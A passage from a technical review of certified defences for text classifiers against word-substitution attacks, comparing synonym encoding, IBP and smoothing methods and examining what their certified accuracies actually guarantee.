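| excellent / good, decent, mediocre | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Four separate words | 0% | 100% | 60% |

With a single class, the classifier labels every review positive and gets the 30 "mediocre" reviews wrong. Cutting before "mediocre" corrects these errors, but an attacker can now swap "decent" and "mediocre", so the classifier is not robust on the 40 reviews that use those words. Cutting in the middle is worse because it gives "decent" a negative code, which makes the classifier wrong on the ten "decent" reviews and lets an attacker flip its predictions on all 40 "good" ones. Cutting after "excellent" changes no predictions, because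 both codes are labeled positive.

Keeping all four words separate gives the same accuracies as the cut before "mediocre", but the codes alone no longer guarantee anything, so someone has to check the variants of each review.

Merging all the words in this short chain into one code gives the highest robust accuracy. Cutting the chain becomes more attractive as it gets longer, because a cut exposes only the words on either side of it, while merging removes every distinction along the chain.

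### The Synonym Encoding Method

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, introduced a greedy way to make the cuts. Their Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) takes a word's synonyms to be its ten nearest counter-fitted neighbours within a distance of 0.5. It goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least frequent and skips words that already have a code. For each remaining word, it does the following:

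1. If any of the word's synonyms has a code, the word takes the code of the nearest such synonym.
2. Otherwise, the word becomes a new code.
3. All the word's synonyms that still have no code receive the same code as the word.

The codes are words, so an ordinary classifier can take the encoded text as input. Wang, Jin and colleagues train the classifier in the normal way.

In the four-word chain, SEM starts with "good", the most frequent word, and gives its code to "excellent" and "decent". Next, "mediocre" also gets the code "good" because its neighbour "decent" already has it, so all four words end up in one class. If "excellent" and "mediocre" had been the two most frequent words, each would have started its own class, with "good" joining "excellent" and "decent" joining "mediocre".

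Starting with frequent words also gives the full guarantee to words that make up much of the text, provided the attacker uses the same synonym lists. When a word becomes a new code, none of its synonyms has a code yet, so all of them receive the new one and the assumption of the proof holds completely for that word. Words that join a class later may have synonyms in other classes. The order probably also helps to keep "good" and "bad" apart, since both are common enough to start classes before the algorithm reaches the rarer words that connect them.

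When Wang, Jin and colleagues processed the IMDB vocabulary in random order instead of by frequency, clean accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy under attack was much lower. Sorting only the 5,000 most frequent words restored most of the robustness for CNNs and LSTMs, and sorting 400 was enough for BERT.

### Robust Encodings

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, choose the cuts by minimising an explicit cost. They built the method for typos and tested it only on them, but say that it extends easily to synonyms. It balances stability, which is high when a word's substitutes reach few different codes, against fidelity, which is high when the codes preserve the differences between words. Written as a cost, with ρ(w) as the frequency of word w, their objective is

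(1 − γ) · Σ ρ(w) · (number of codes reachable from w) + γ · Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

The vector v(w) has a 1 in the position for w and 0 everywhere else, and μ(w) is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over the class of w. Merging a rare word with a common one loses little fidelity because the average stays close to the common word's vector, but merging two common words loses much more. The algorithm starts with every word in its own class and repeatedly merges the pair of linked classes that lowers the objective most, until no merger lowers it.

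At γ = 0, the algorithm considers only stability and merges whole chains. At γ = 1, every word keeps its own code. For the four-word chain, γ = 0.3, the value Jones and colleagues chose for typos, puts all the words in one class, while γ = 0.65 leads to the cut before "mediocre". This cut separates the negative word from the positive ones only by coincidence, because the objective includes only frequencies and links. Ignoring meaning matters less for typos, because a misspelling usually belongs to the more common of the words it could have come from, whereas a rare synonym can have its own meaning.

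When some words can reach several codes, Jones and colleagues compute robustness by running the classifier on every encoding an attacker can produce. The number of encodings is the product of the numbers of codes reachable at each position. It can be tiny even when B(x) is enormous, because many texts can share an encoding and each encoding needs only one check. This method gives the exact robust accuracy, whereas IBP gives only a lower bound.

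A review with 13 words that can each reach two codes has 8,192 encodings to check. With 14 such words it has 16,384, above the limit of 10,000 that Jones and colleagues set. They count any text above the limit as a success for the attacker. This affected only 0.009% of the test examples in their typo experiments, but the average IMDB review has 229 words and could easily exceed the limit with synonyms. A substitution budget greatly reduces the number of encodings to check. With a budget of two swaps, a review with 50 such words has 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276 encodings.

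Typo experiments show how much the shape of the classes matters. In one, the attacker could rearrange the letters inside a word but not change its first or last letter. Words that can turn into each other in this way already form separate classes, so no chains of words have to be split. With these codes, BERT's clean and robust accuracy on the two-class SST were both 93.2%, compared with a clean accuracy of 93.8% without them.

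In the second case, the attacker could insert, delete, replace or swap letters, which links unrelated words through shared misspellings. Merging whole chains of linked words lowered clean accuracy to 80.6%, with a robust accuracy of 80.1%. Cutting the chains raised these figures to 83.1% and 80.7%. Synonyms defined by nearest neighbours resemble this case, and the class of 19,122 words suggests that their chains are long.

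### How well synonym codes hold up

Wang, Jin and colleagues tested SEM on BERT with 200 IMDB reviews per attack. With SEM, BERT's accuracy was 89.5% on unaltered text and 89.3% under each of three attacks. With normal training, it was 92.3% on unaltered text but at most 40.7% under attack.

*Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* found SEM much less robust than the original experiments did. On IMDB, the accuracy of its BERT model with SEM fell from 89.9% on clean text to 69.2% under the PSO attack. The paper attributes the difference to the number of substitutes available to the attacker. It allowed eight neighbours per word, and says that the original SEM experiments allowed four. With more substitutes, an attacker is more likely to find one with a different code.

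The same paper compares SEM with IBP training on smaller networks. Here "under attack" means the lowest accuracy under PWWS, PSO and the genetic attack, each run on 1,000 test texts. The Yelp reviews in this comparison have five classes.

| Classifier | SEM, clean | SEM, under attack | IBP, clean | IBP, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | 87.6% | 61.5% | 81.7% | 75.9% |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 86.8% | 61.9% | 77.6% | 67.5% |
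| CNN, Yelp | 60.1% | 32.4% | 52.1% | 47.7% |
| BiLSTM, Yelp | 61.9% | 33.7% | 42.6% | 40.6% |
| CNN, Yahoo! Answers | 70.1% | 51.9% | 63.1% | 54.8% |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo! Answers | 72.3% | 55.4% | 54.3% | 47.0% |

SEM has higher clean accuracy in every row, but IBP is more accurate under attack in every row except the last. If the proof's assumption held, SEM's accuracy would be the same with and without an attack, apart from sampling error. The gaps of 17 to 28 points show how often an attacker can reach a harmful code.

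Bouri and Saoud also list SEM's accuracy for the IMDB CNN as 87.6% on unaltered text and 62.2% under PWWS. Most of the drop more likely comes from neighbours to which SEM had assigned different codes than from WordNet synonyms. PWWS normally uses WordNet, whose synonyms need not respect classes built from word vectors, but it may not have done so here. The SEM figures match those in *Robust Textual Embedding* exactly, and *Robust Textual Embedding* defines synonyms as the eight nearest counter-fitted neighbours in all its experiments. The three attacks also give nearly equal results, between 61.5% and 63.5%, as one would expect if they shared a list of substitutes.

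### Cheap training and lost distinctions

Synonym codes add little training time. *Robust Textual Embedding* reports that an epoch for a BiLSTM on Yahoo! Answers took 13 minutes with normal training, 16 with SEM and 953 with IBP. For BERT, SEM added no measurable time. Developers can also build the codes once and reuse them for other tasks, whereas certified training has to start again for each task.

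For the IMDB CNN, SEM makes fewer errors overall than IBP if attackers alter less than about 30% of the reviews, based on accuracies under PWWS of 62.2% for SEM and 75.9% for IBP. But IBP can also certify individual reviews. SEM could do so too, by checking whether all the allowed substitutes for each word in a text share that word's code, or by checking every reachable encoding as Jones and colleagues do. Neither SEM's original experiments nor the later comparisons report how many reviews would pass these checks.

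The effect of the lost distinctions on accuracy is harder to judge. Wang, Jin and colleagues argue that it is small, because replacing 10% of the words in news articles with random dictionary words lowered a normal CNN's accuracy by only 2.4%. This is weak evidence for sentiment classification, because a news article has many words that reveal its topic, and random replacement leaves most of them in place. Merging "mediocre" with "good" would affect every review that contains either word. SEM's clean accuracies are more direct evidence. On IMDB, the loss is about two points for CNNs and BiLSTMs and two to three for BERT.

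Giving each word one code also works badly for words with several meanings. In an example from *Robust Textual Embedding*, "substantial" belongs to two groups of synonyms, but SEM can give it only one code, which separates it from the other group. The paper's method moves the vectors of synonyms together without merging them, so it can keep "substantial" partly linked to both groups. After training, the average distance from "substantial" was 0.0004 to the first group, 3.85 to the second and 6.69 to an unrelated one. The same method gave the IMDB CNN a clean accuracy of 88.1% and at least 81.1% under the three attacks. But the vectors of synonyms still differ slightly, so the two-line proof no longer applies, and a certificate would again need bounds on the network.

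## What a certificate promises, given its substitution set

A certificate for a classifier f and a text x of n words proves a single sentence:

for every text x̃ with x̃ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) at every position i from 1 to n, f(x̃) = f(x).

A certificate covers every text formed by substituting words from the sets S(x, i), which makes it stronger than any attack result, but the words in those sets need not be synonyms. The proof would work the same way if the sets contained antonyms or random words.

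With randomized smoothing, f returns the majority vote, and the statement holds only with high probability. Certified accuracy uses the correct label in place of f(x).

### From no substitutes to the whole vocabulary

The smallest substitution set for a word contains only the word itself. If every word has this set, B(x) contains only x, the box around each word is a single point, and IBP computes the ordinary logits. Certified accuracy then equals clean accuracy, so Jia and colleagues' normally trained IMDB CNN would have a certified accuracy of 89% without being robust to any substitution.

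At the other extreme, any word may replace any other. All texts of the same length then have the same perturbation set, and a classifier with a certificate for one of them must give them all the same label, so a certified label can depend only on length. Suppose half of all reviews have 100 words and 60% of these are positive, while the other half have 300 words and 55% of these are negative. The best possible robust accuracy is then 57.5%.

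Real substitution sets lie between these extremes, and enlarging them makes certification harder. If S(x, i) ⊆ S′(x, i) at every position, then B(x) ⊆ B′(x), so the lowest margin over B′(x) can't exceed the lowest margin over B(x). For a fixed classifier, robust accuracy therefore falls or stays the same as the sets grow. So does certified accuracy with IBP, because the larger set's box contains the smaller set's box and every interval rule preserves this containment.

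Linear bounds can break this rule when the verifier chooses its lines by a heuristic. Suppose again that y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), and that we need to prove y stays below 1.5. A simple heuristic sets the slope of a ReLU's lower line to 1 if the ReLU's input range extends further above zero than below, and to 0 otherwise. For x in [0, 3], the input x − 1 lies in [−1, 2], so the slope is 1 and the upper bound on y is 1. For x in [0, 1.8], the slope is 0 and the upper bound is 1.8. The proof therefore succeeds only on the larger interval, but it also covers the smaller one, so a verifier that keeps the proof can use it to certify both.

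Allowing fewer substitutes can therefore raise a paper's certified accuracy. Nearly half of the words in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary have no neighbours, and where those words appear, the certificate guarantees no more than an ordinary prediction does.

### When a certificate proves an error

Some substitutes change a text's correct label. Suppose that x has the correct label y, but B(x) contains a text x̃ that human readers would label differently. A certificate that the classifier outputs y on all of B(x) then guarantees that the classifier is wrong on x̃.

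If the perturbation set of a text x contains a text that human readers would label differently from x, a perfect classifier, which agrees with human readers on every text, could not have a certificate for x. If 10% of the test examples had such a text in their perturbation sets, the perfect classifier's robust accuracy would be 90%, and any classifier with a higher score would be wrong on some of those texts. Higher certified accuracy is therefore desirable only up to a limit that depends on the substitution sets.

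Jia and colleagues chose their substitution sets so that the altered text would probably keep its label. As evidence, they cite a human test by Alzantot and colleagues, in which 92.3% of the volunteers' answers matched the original sentiment. But the genetic attack in that test could change at most 20% of a review's words. Jia and colleagues' certificates have no such limit, so they also cover texts in which every word with a substitute has changed.

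### What human readers make of altered texts

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger test with 378 participants. They ran nine word-substitution attacks from the TextAttack library against sentiment classifiers for IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film reviews. Each participant labelled five successful attacks, mixed with five unaltered texts that were not the originals of those attacks. The unaltered texts provide the comparison that the earlier test lacked.

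Participants gave the correct label to 88.78% of the unaltered texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that 28.14% of the altered texts changed class for human readers. But participants also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

The source of the substitutes made a large difference. The table shows seven of the nine attacks.

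| Attack | Source of substitutes | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered text) | – | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% |
| Genetic attack, version of Jia and colleagues | Counter-fitted vectors | 84.2% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's guesses for a hidden word | 71.1% |
| PSO | HowNet | 63.5% |
| BAE | BERT's guesses | 55.4% |
| CLARE | Language model's guesses for a hidden word | 55.4% |

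The two attacks that used counter-fitted vectors did best, and neither result differs significantly from the result for unaltered text. This is good news for certification, where most substitution sets come from counter-fitted vectors. The attacks that used language models did worst. These models produce words that fit the context, but a word that fits in a film review can still reverse its verdict.

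The 84.2% for the genetic attack has a margin of error of about five points, because 378 participants with five altered texts each, spread over nine attacks, give only about 210 answers per attack. The true difference from unaltered text could be anywhere from zero to almost ten points. If 4.6% of the attacked reviews had changed label, a perfect classifier could reach a robust accuracy of at most about 95% on the attacked reviews. That is far above the 74.2% of the best certified CNN, so invalid substitutes of this kind would explain little of the CNN's shortfall.

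However, nobody has read most of the texts in a perturbation set. An attack usually stops at the first text that fools the classifier, and other texts in B(x) can contain many more swaps. Those texts may be further from the original in meaning, which would lower the limit. But an attack selects swaps that change a classifier's answer, and these may change a reader's answer more often than random swaps do.

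Participants also judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be "computer-altered" and identified 52.38% of the changed words. An attacker who must also convince a human reader, such as someone writing a fake news story, can't use most of these texts. The guarantee still holds if it covers them, but training for that coverage may reduce accuracy to defend against attacks that would fail anyway.

### Few substitutes are dictionary synonyms

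In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked the substitutes against a dictionary, rather than asking readers, to find out where the bad ones come from. They cite two earlier human evaluations, by Morris and colleagues (2020) and Hauser and colleagues (2021), which found that altered texts often have grammatical errors, lose the original meaning and are easy to spot. Dyrmishi and colleagues count ten participants and two attacks in the Morris evaluation.

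Chiang and Lee first examined PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS merges the lists. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and "commend" is a synonym in that sense. PWWS can also use "urge", which belongs to a different sense, as in recommending that people stay at home. Chiang and Lee used a program to determine the sense of each original word in 4,140 successful attacks on a news classifier. Of 26,600 replacements, 20.2% matched that sense and 75.4% were synonyms in another sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

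Their second experiment examined the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of each word that TextFooler had replaced. On average, the 30 included 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 in a wrong sense, 1.55 other forms of the same word and no antonyms. The remaining 27 or so had none of these relations to the original word in WordNet. Certification papers usually allow at most eight neighbours within a distance limit, and the nearest eight are probably better than the next 22. But even if those eight included all the right-sense synonyms, there would be only about one such synonym for every five words replaced.

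These findings are compatible with the human labels because Chiang and Lee ask whether a swap preserves meaning, while for a sentiment certificate, a swap only has to preserve the label. Readers still recognised the sentiment of 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, although TextFooler uses the same vectors. In the altered reviews of Jia and colleagues, "three great actors" becomes "three great protagonists", and "the latest mall fashions" becomes "the last mall fashions". These replacements are not synonyms in context, but they do not affect the verdict on the film.

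In an example about a film from Huang and colleagues, changing "fails loudly" to "fails aloud" switched a classifier's prediction from negative to positive. "Aloud" is a poor substitute, since a film can't fail aloud, but "fails aloud in execution" still means that the film failed. The new prediction was therefore wrong, and it is reasonable for a certificate to forbid the switch.

Other swaps are more harmful. In another review, "rarely funny" becomes "rarely hilarious", which is much milder criticism because a show can be funny without being hilarious. "Hilarious" is a fair substitute for "funny" in most sentences, but after "rarely" the stronger word weakens the complaint. A list of substitutes for single words can't account for this, and a language model filter only checks whether the phrase is probable.

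Whether a swap preserves the label also depends on the task. The SNLI premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". Replacing "animals" with "pets" changes the correct label from entailment to neutral, because the dogs might be strays. The same swap in a film review would rarely change the label. Entailment therefore needs stricter substitution sets than sentiment, but Jia and colleagues build both in the same way. The human tests of Alzantot and colleagues and of Dyrmishi and colleagues used only reviews, so they do not directly support the SNLI certificates.

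### Attackers with another lexicon

A certificate doesn't generally cover synonyms outside its substitution set. Bouri and Saoud object that most certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonym set, which they call unrealistic because attackers can choose any synonyms.

A certificate for a set of substitutes also covers every subset, so the defender's list only needs to include everything on the attacker's. Merging counter-fitted neighbours, WordNet and HowNet would cover attackers who use any of the three, or all of them in one text. But the merged sets would also include every source's invalid substitutes, and certified accuracy would fall.

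A classifier may also be robust to substitutions outside its set, though the certificate does not cover them. Bouri and Saoud list an IBP-trained CNN on IMDB with 75.9% accuracy under PWWS, 76.0% under the genetic attack and 75.9% under PSO. They describe these attacks as drawing substitutes from WordNet, counter-fitted vectors and HowNet, respectively. If so, IBP training on one lexicon protected the network equally well against substitutions from the other two.

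But these figures, like their SEM figures, appear to come from *Robust Textual Embedding*, where all three attacks probably used the same list of counter-fitted neighbours. The figures are therefore evidence of robustness to three search strategies, but only weak evidence of robustness to three lexicons.

Zhao and colleagues tested classifiers on paraphrases and edits, which none of the classifiers had seen in training. One attack paraphrases a text by changing its sentence structure. The other repeats, deletes and replaces words, with an edit distance of 10 on Yelp and 50 on IMDB. Both attacks also use word substitutions. The table compares the results with certified accuracy for substitutions alone. CISS is the smoothing method of Zhao and colleagues, and SAFER is that of Ye and colleagues.

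| Method | Yelp, substitutions only | Yelp, with paraphrase | Yelp, with edits | IMDB, substitutions only | IMDB, with paraphrase | IMDB, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 83.81% | 73.7% | 75.3% | 68.60% | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| SAFER | 80.63% | 67.1% | 69.0% | 69.20% | 66.4% | 66.2% |
| CISS | 90.58% | 80.7% | 83.1% | 76.45% | 74.4% | 74.3% |

Unseen attacks lowered the reported accuracy by at most three points on IMDB and by 7 to 14 on Yelp. Zhao and colleagues label these new figures certified accuracy against word substitution in the caption, but call the robustness to unseen attacks empirical in the text. They probably altered each text first and then computed a certificate for word swaps around the result. Such a certificate covers further swaps in the altered text, but no other paraphrases or edits.

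Ye and colleagues suggest a more radical way to cover unlisted words, which is to represent every word outside the classifier's vocabulary by one "unknown" symbol and add this symbol to every word's substitution set. The certificate would then cover any unlisted word, including misspellings. This approach needs a substitution budget, because without one B(x) would contain a text made up entirely of unknown symbols, which every text of the same length shares. The label could then depend only on length, as it does when every word may replace every other.

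The IMDB classifiers of Jia and colleagues have a similar gap because they ignore all words outside the counter-fitted vocabulary. An attacker can in effect delete "terrible" by replacing it with a rare or misspelled word outside that vocabulary, and the certificates don't cover deletions.

### Certifying the text that arrives

In experiments, researchers certify unaltered test texts. If a classifier labels a text x correctly and that prediction is certified, it also correctly labels every x̃ that an attacker can make from x with the allowed substitutions. Certified accuracy therefore estimates the share of future texts of the same kind that are safe from such attacks, whether or not the substitutions are reversible.

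A deployed classifier can certify only the text t that it receives. If an attacker produced t from x, then x must be in B(t) for the certificate to show that f(x) = f(t).

Suppose that a may replace b whenever b may replace a, regardless of context. If t ∈ B(x), then tᵢ may replace xᵢ at every position, so xᵢ may replace tᵢ, and x ∈ B(t). If the attack succeeds, f(x) ≠ f(t), so B(t) contains two texts with different labels, x and t, and no sound method can certify t. A company could act automatically on certified texts and have people read the rest, which would include every successful attack from within the substitution sets. For the CNN of Jia and colleagues, at most about a quarter of unaltered reviews would need a human reader if the sets had this property.

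The substitution sets aren't symmetric, because both the nearest-neighbour lists and the language model filter can allow a swap in only one direction. The filter can also break symmetry even if every swap is reversible on its own, because the words around position i may have changed by the time the classifier receives t.

For example, let the original contain "quick meal", with "fast" as a possible substitute for "quick" and "food" for "meal", and the reverse. Suppose a language model gives the four versions these log probabilities:

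| | meal | food |
|---|---|---|
| quick | −20 | −24 |
| fast | −24 | −18 |

The filter allows a swap to lower the log probability by at most 5. Starting from "quick meal", each swap alone lowers it by 4, so the filter accepts both, and B(x) contains "fast food". If only one word has been swapped, the filter also allows swapping it back, since this raises the probability. But "fast food" is a common phrase, and changing either word lowers its log probability by 6. The filter rejects both changes, so "quick meal" is not in the perturbation set of "fast food", and a certificate for the received text does not cover the original.

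One repair is to collect all the words that could have been at each position before the attack. If N(v) is the unfiltered list of substitutes for v, with v itself included, let

R(t, i) = { v : tᵢ ∈ N(v) }.

The filter only removes substitutes, so the original word must be in R(t, i). A certificate for all combinations of words from these sets therefore covers every possible original text. However, the sets can be larger, because a common word may be a neighbour of many more than eight others, even though each word has at most eight neighbours.

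### Why 87.35% and 76.45% are not comparable

Ye and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB for SAFER with BERT. Two years later, Zhao and colleagues reported 76.45% for CISS, 7.2 points above the runner-up, SAFER, at 69.20%. SAFER therefore scored 18 points lower in the second paper than in the first. The IBP method of Jia and colleagues appears in all three papers, so it can serve as a control.

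| Paper | Allowed substitutes | Test reviews | IBP with a CNN | SAFER with BERT | CISS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Up to 8 neighbours, language model filter | 1,000 | 74.2% | – | – |
| Ye and colleagues | Own table, cosine at least 0.8 | 1,250 | 79.74% | 87.35% | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | Table of Jia and colleagues, no filter | 25,000 | 68.60% | 69.20% | 76.45% |

IBP also loses 11 points between the last two papers, although it uses neither BERT nor random sampling. The most likely cause is Zhao and colleagues' synonym table, which they describe as more complicated than SAFER's. IBP's result is also lower without the language model filter, which fits the rule that larger sets are harder to certify, although the papers trained separate networks.

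The synonym table also affects SAFER through the size of the groups it creates. For each word, SAFER first collects all words that it can reach through a chain of synonyms. It then draws random replacements from the 100 nearest words in this group, or from the whole group if it is smaller. If a group has 100 words or fewer, they all share one list of replacements, so swapping them doesn't affect the vote. In a larger group, two synonyms can have different lists, and each possible swap between such synonyms weakens the certificate.

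These losses add up quickly when the attacker may change every word. If qᵢ is the smallest overlap between the list at position i and the list of any allowed substitute, the leading class must be ahead by more than

2 · (1 − q₁q₂ ⋯ qₙ).

With an overlap of 99% at 40 positions and 100% elsewhere, the required lead is 66 percentage points. If the overlap at those 40 positions is 98%, the required lead is 111 points, which is impossible because a lead can't exceed 100. The long chains in Jia and colleagues' table, which link "good" to "bad", are a particularly bad case for SAFER.

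Longer lists increase the overlap but make the random texts harder to classify. When Ye and colleagues tested a CNN with their own table, increasing the list length from 20 to 100 words raised certified accuracy from 65.58% to 81.16%. At 1,000 words, certified accuracy was down to 65.13%, and clean accuracy had fallen from 88.47% to 67.54%. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that SAFER's chains connect unrelated words and lower its clean accuracy.

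Other differences between the papers seem too small to explain the gap. The margin of error for 1,250 reviews is about two points. Ye and colleagues accept a 1% chance of a false certificate and Zhao and colleagues accept 0.1%, but with SAFER's 5,000 samples the stricter limit raises the required lead by less than one point. CISS's certified accuracy fell only from 76.45% to 75.25% when the number of samples went from 30,000 to 300 and the error probability from 0.1% to 5%.

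The best comparison is therefore within Zhao and colleagues' paper, where CISS beats SAFER on the same table. These papers don't report a result for CISS on SAFER's table, so we can't conclude that it would beat 87.35% there. SAFER's lead over IBP also depends on the setting, at 7.6 points in one paper and 0.6 in the other.

Even the stated thresholds aren't enough to tell which table is larger. Ye and colleagues remove components shared by all the word vectors, which changes the cosines, so the same threshold can allow different words in two versions of the vectors. SAFER's table is therefore not necessarily larger, even though its cosine limit looks more permissive than the distance limit of Alzantot and colleagues.

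### A certified accuracy written out in full

To interpret a certified accuracy, a reader needs the substitution lists themselves, along with any context filter, the budget and the positions that the attacker may change. The paper also has to describe what happens to words outside the vocabulary, which test examples it used and, for smoothing, the error probability. For the 74.2% of Jia and colleagues, the complete statement is roughly this:

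For 742 of 1,000 randomly chosen IMDB test reviews, the CNN gives the correct label no matter how many words are replaced with allowed substitutes. Words outside a 50,000-word vocabulary are deleted first. Each remaining word can be replaced at most once, and its candidate substitutes are up to eight counter-fitted neighbours within a distance limit. A candidate is allowed only if substituting it alone lowers the log probability of the surrounding 13-word window in the original review by at most 5.

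Most of this is in the paper or its appendix. The paper doesn't give the value of the distance limit, but Jia and colleagues published their code and data, so others can rebuild the lists. It would also help to know the share of words in the test reviews that have at least one substitute, which would show how close the sets are to the trivial case in which nothing can change. The share of randomly drawn variants that readers still label correctly would show how often the answer required for certification is right.
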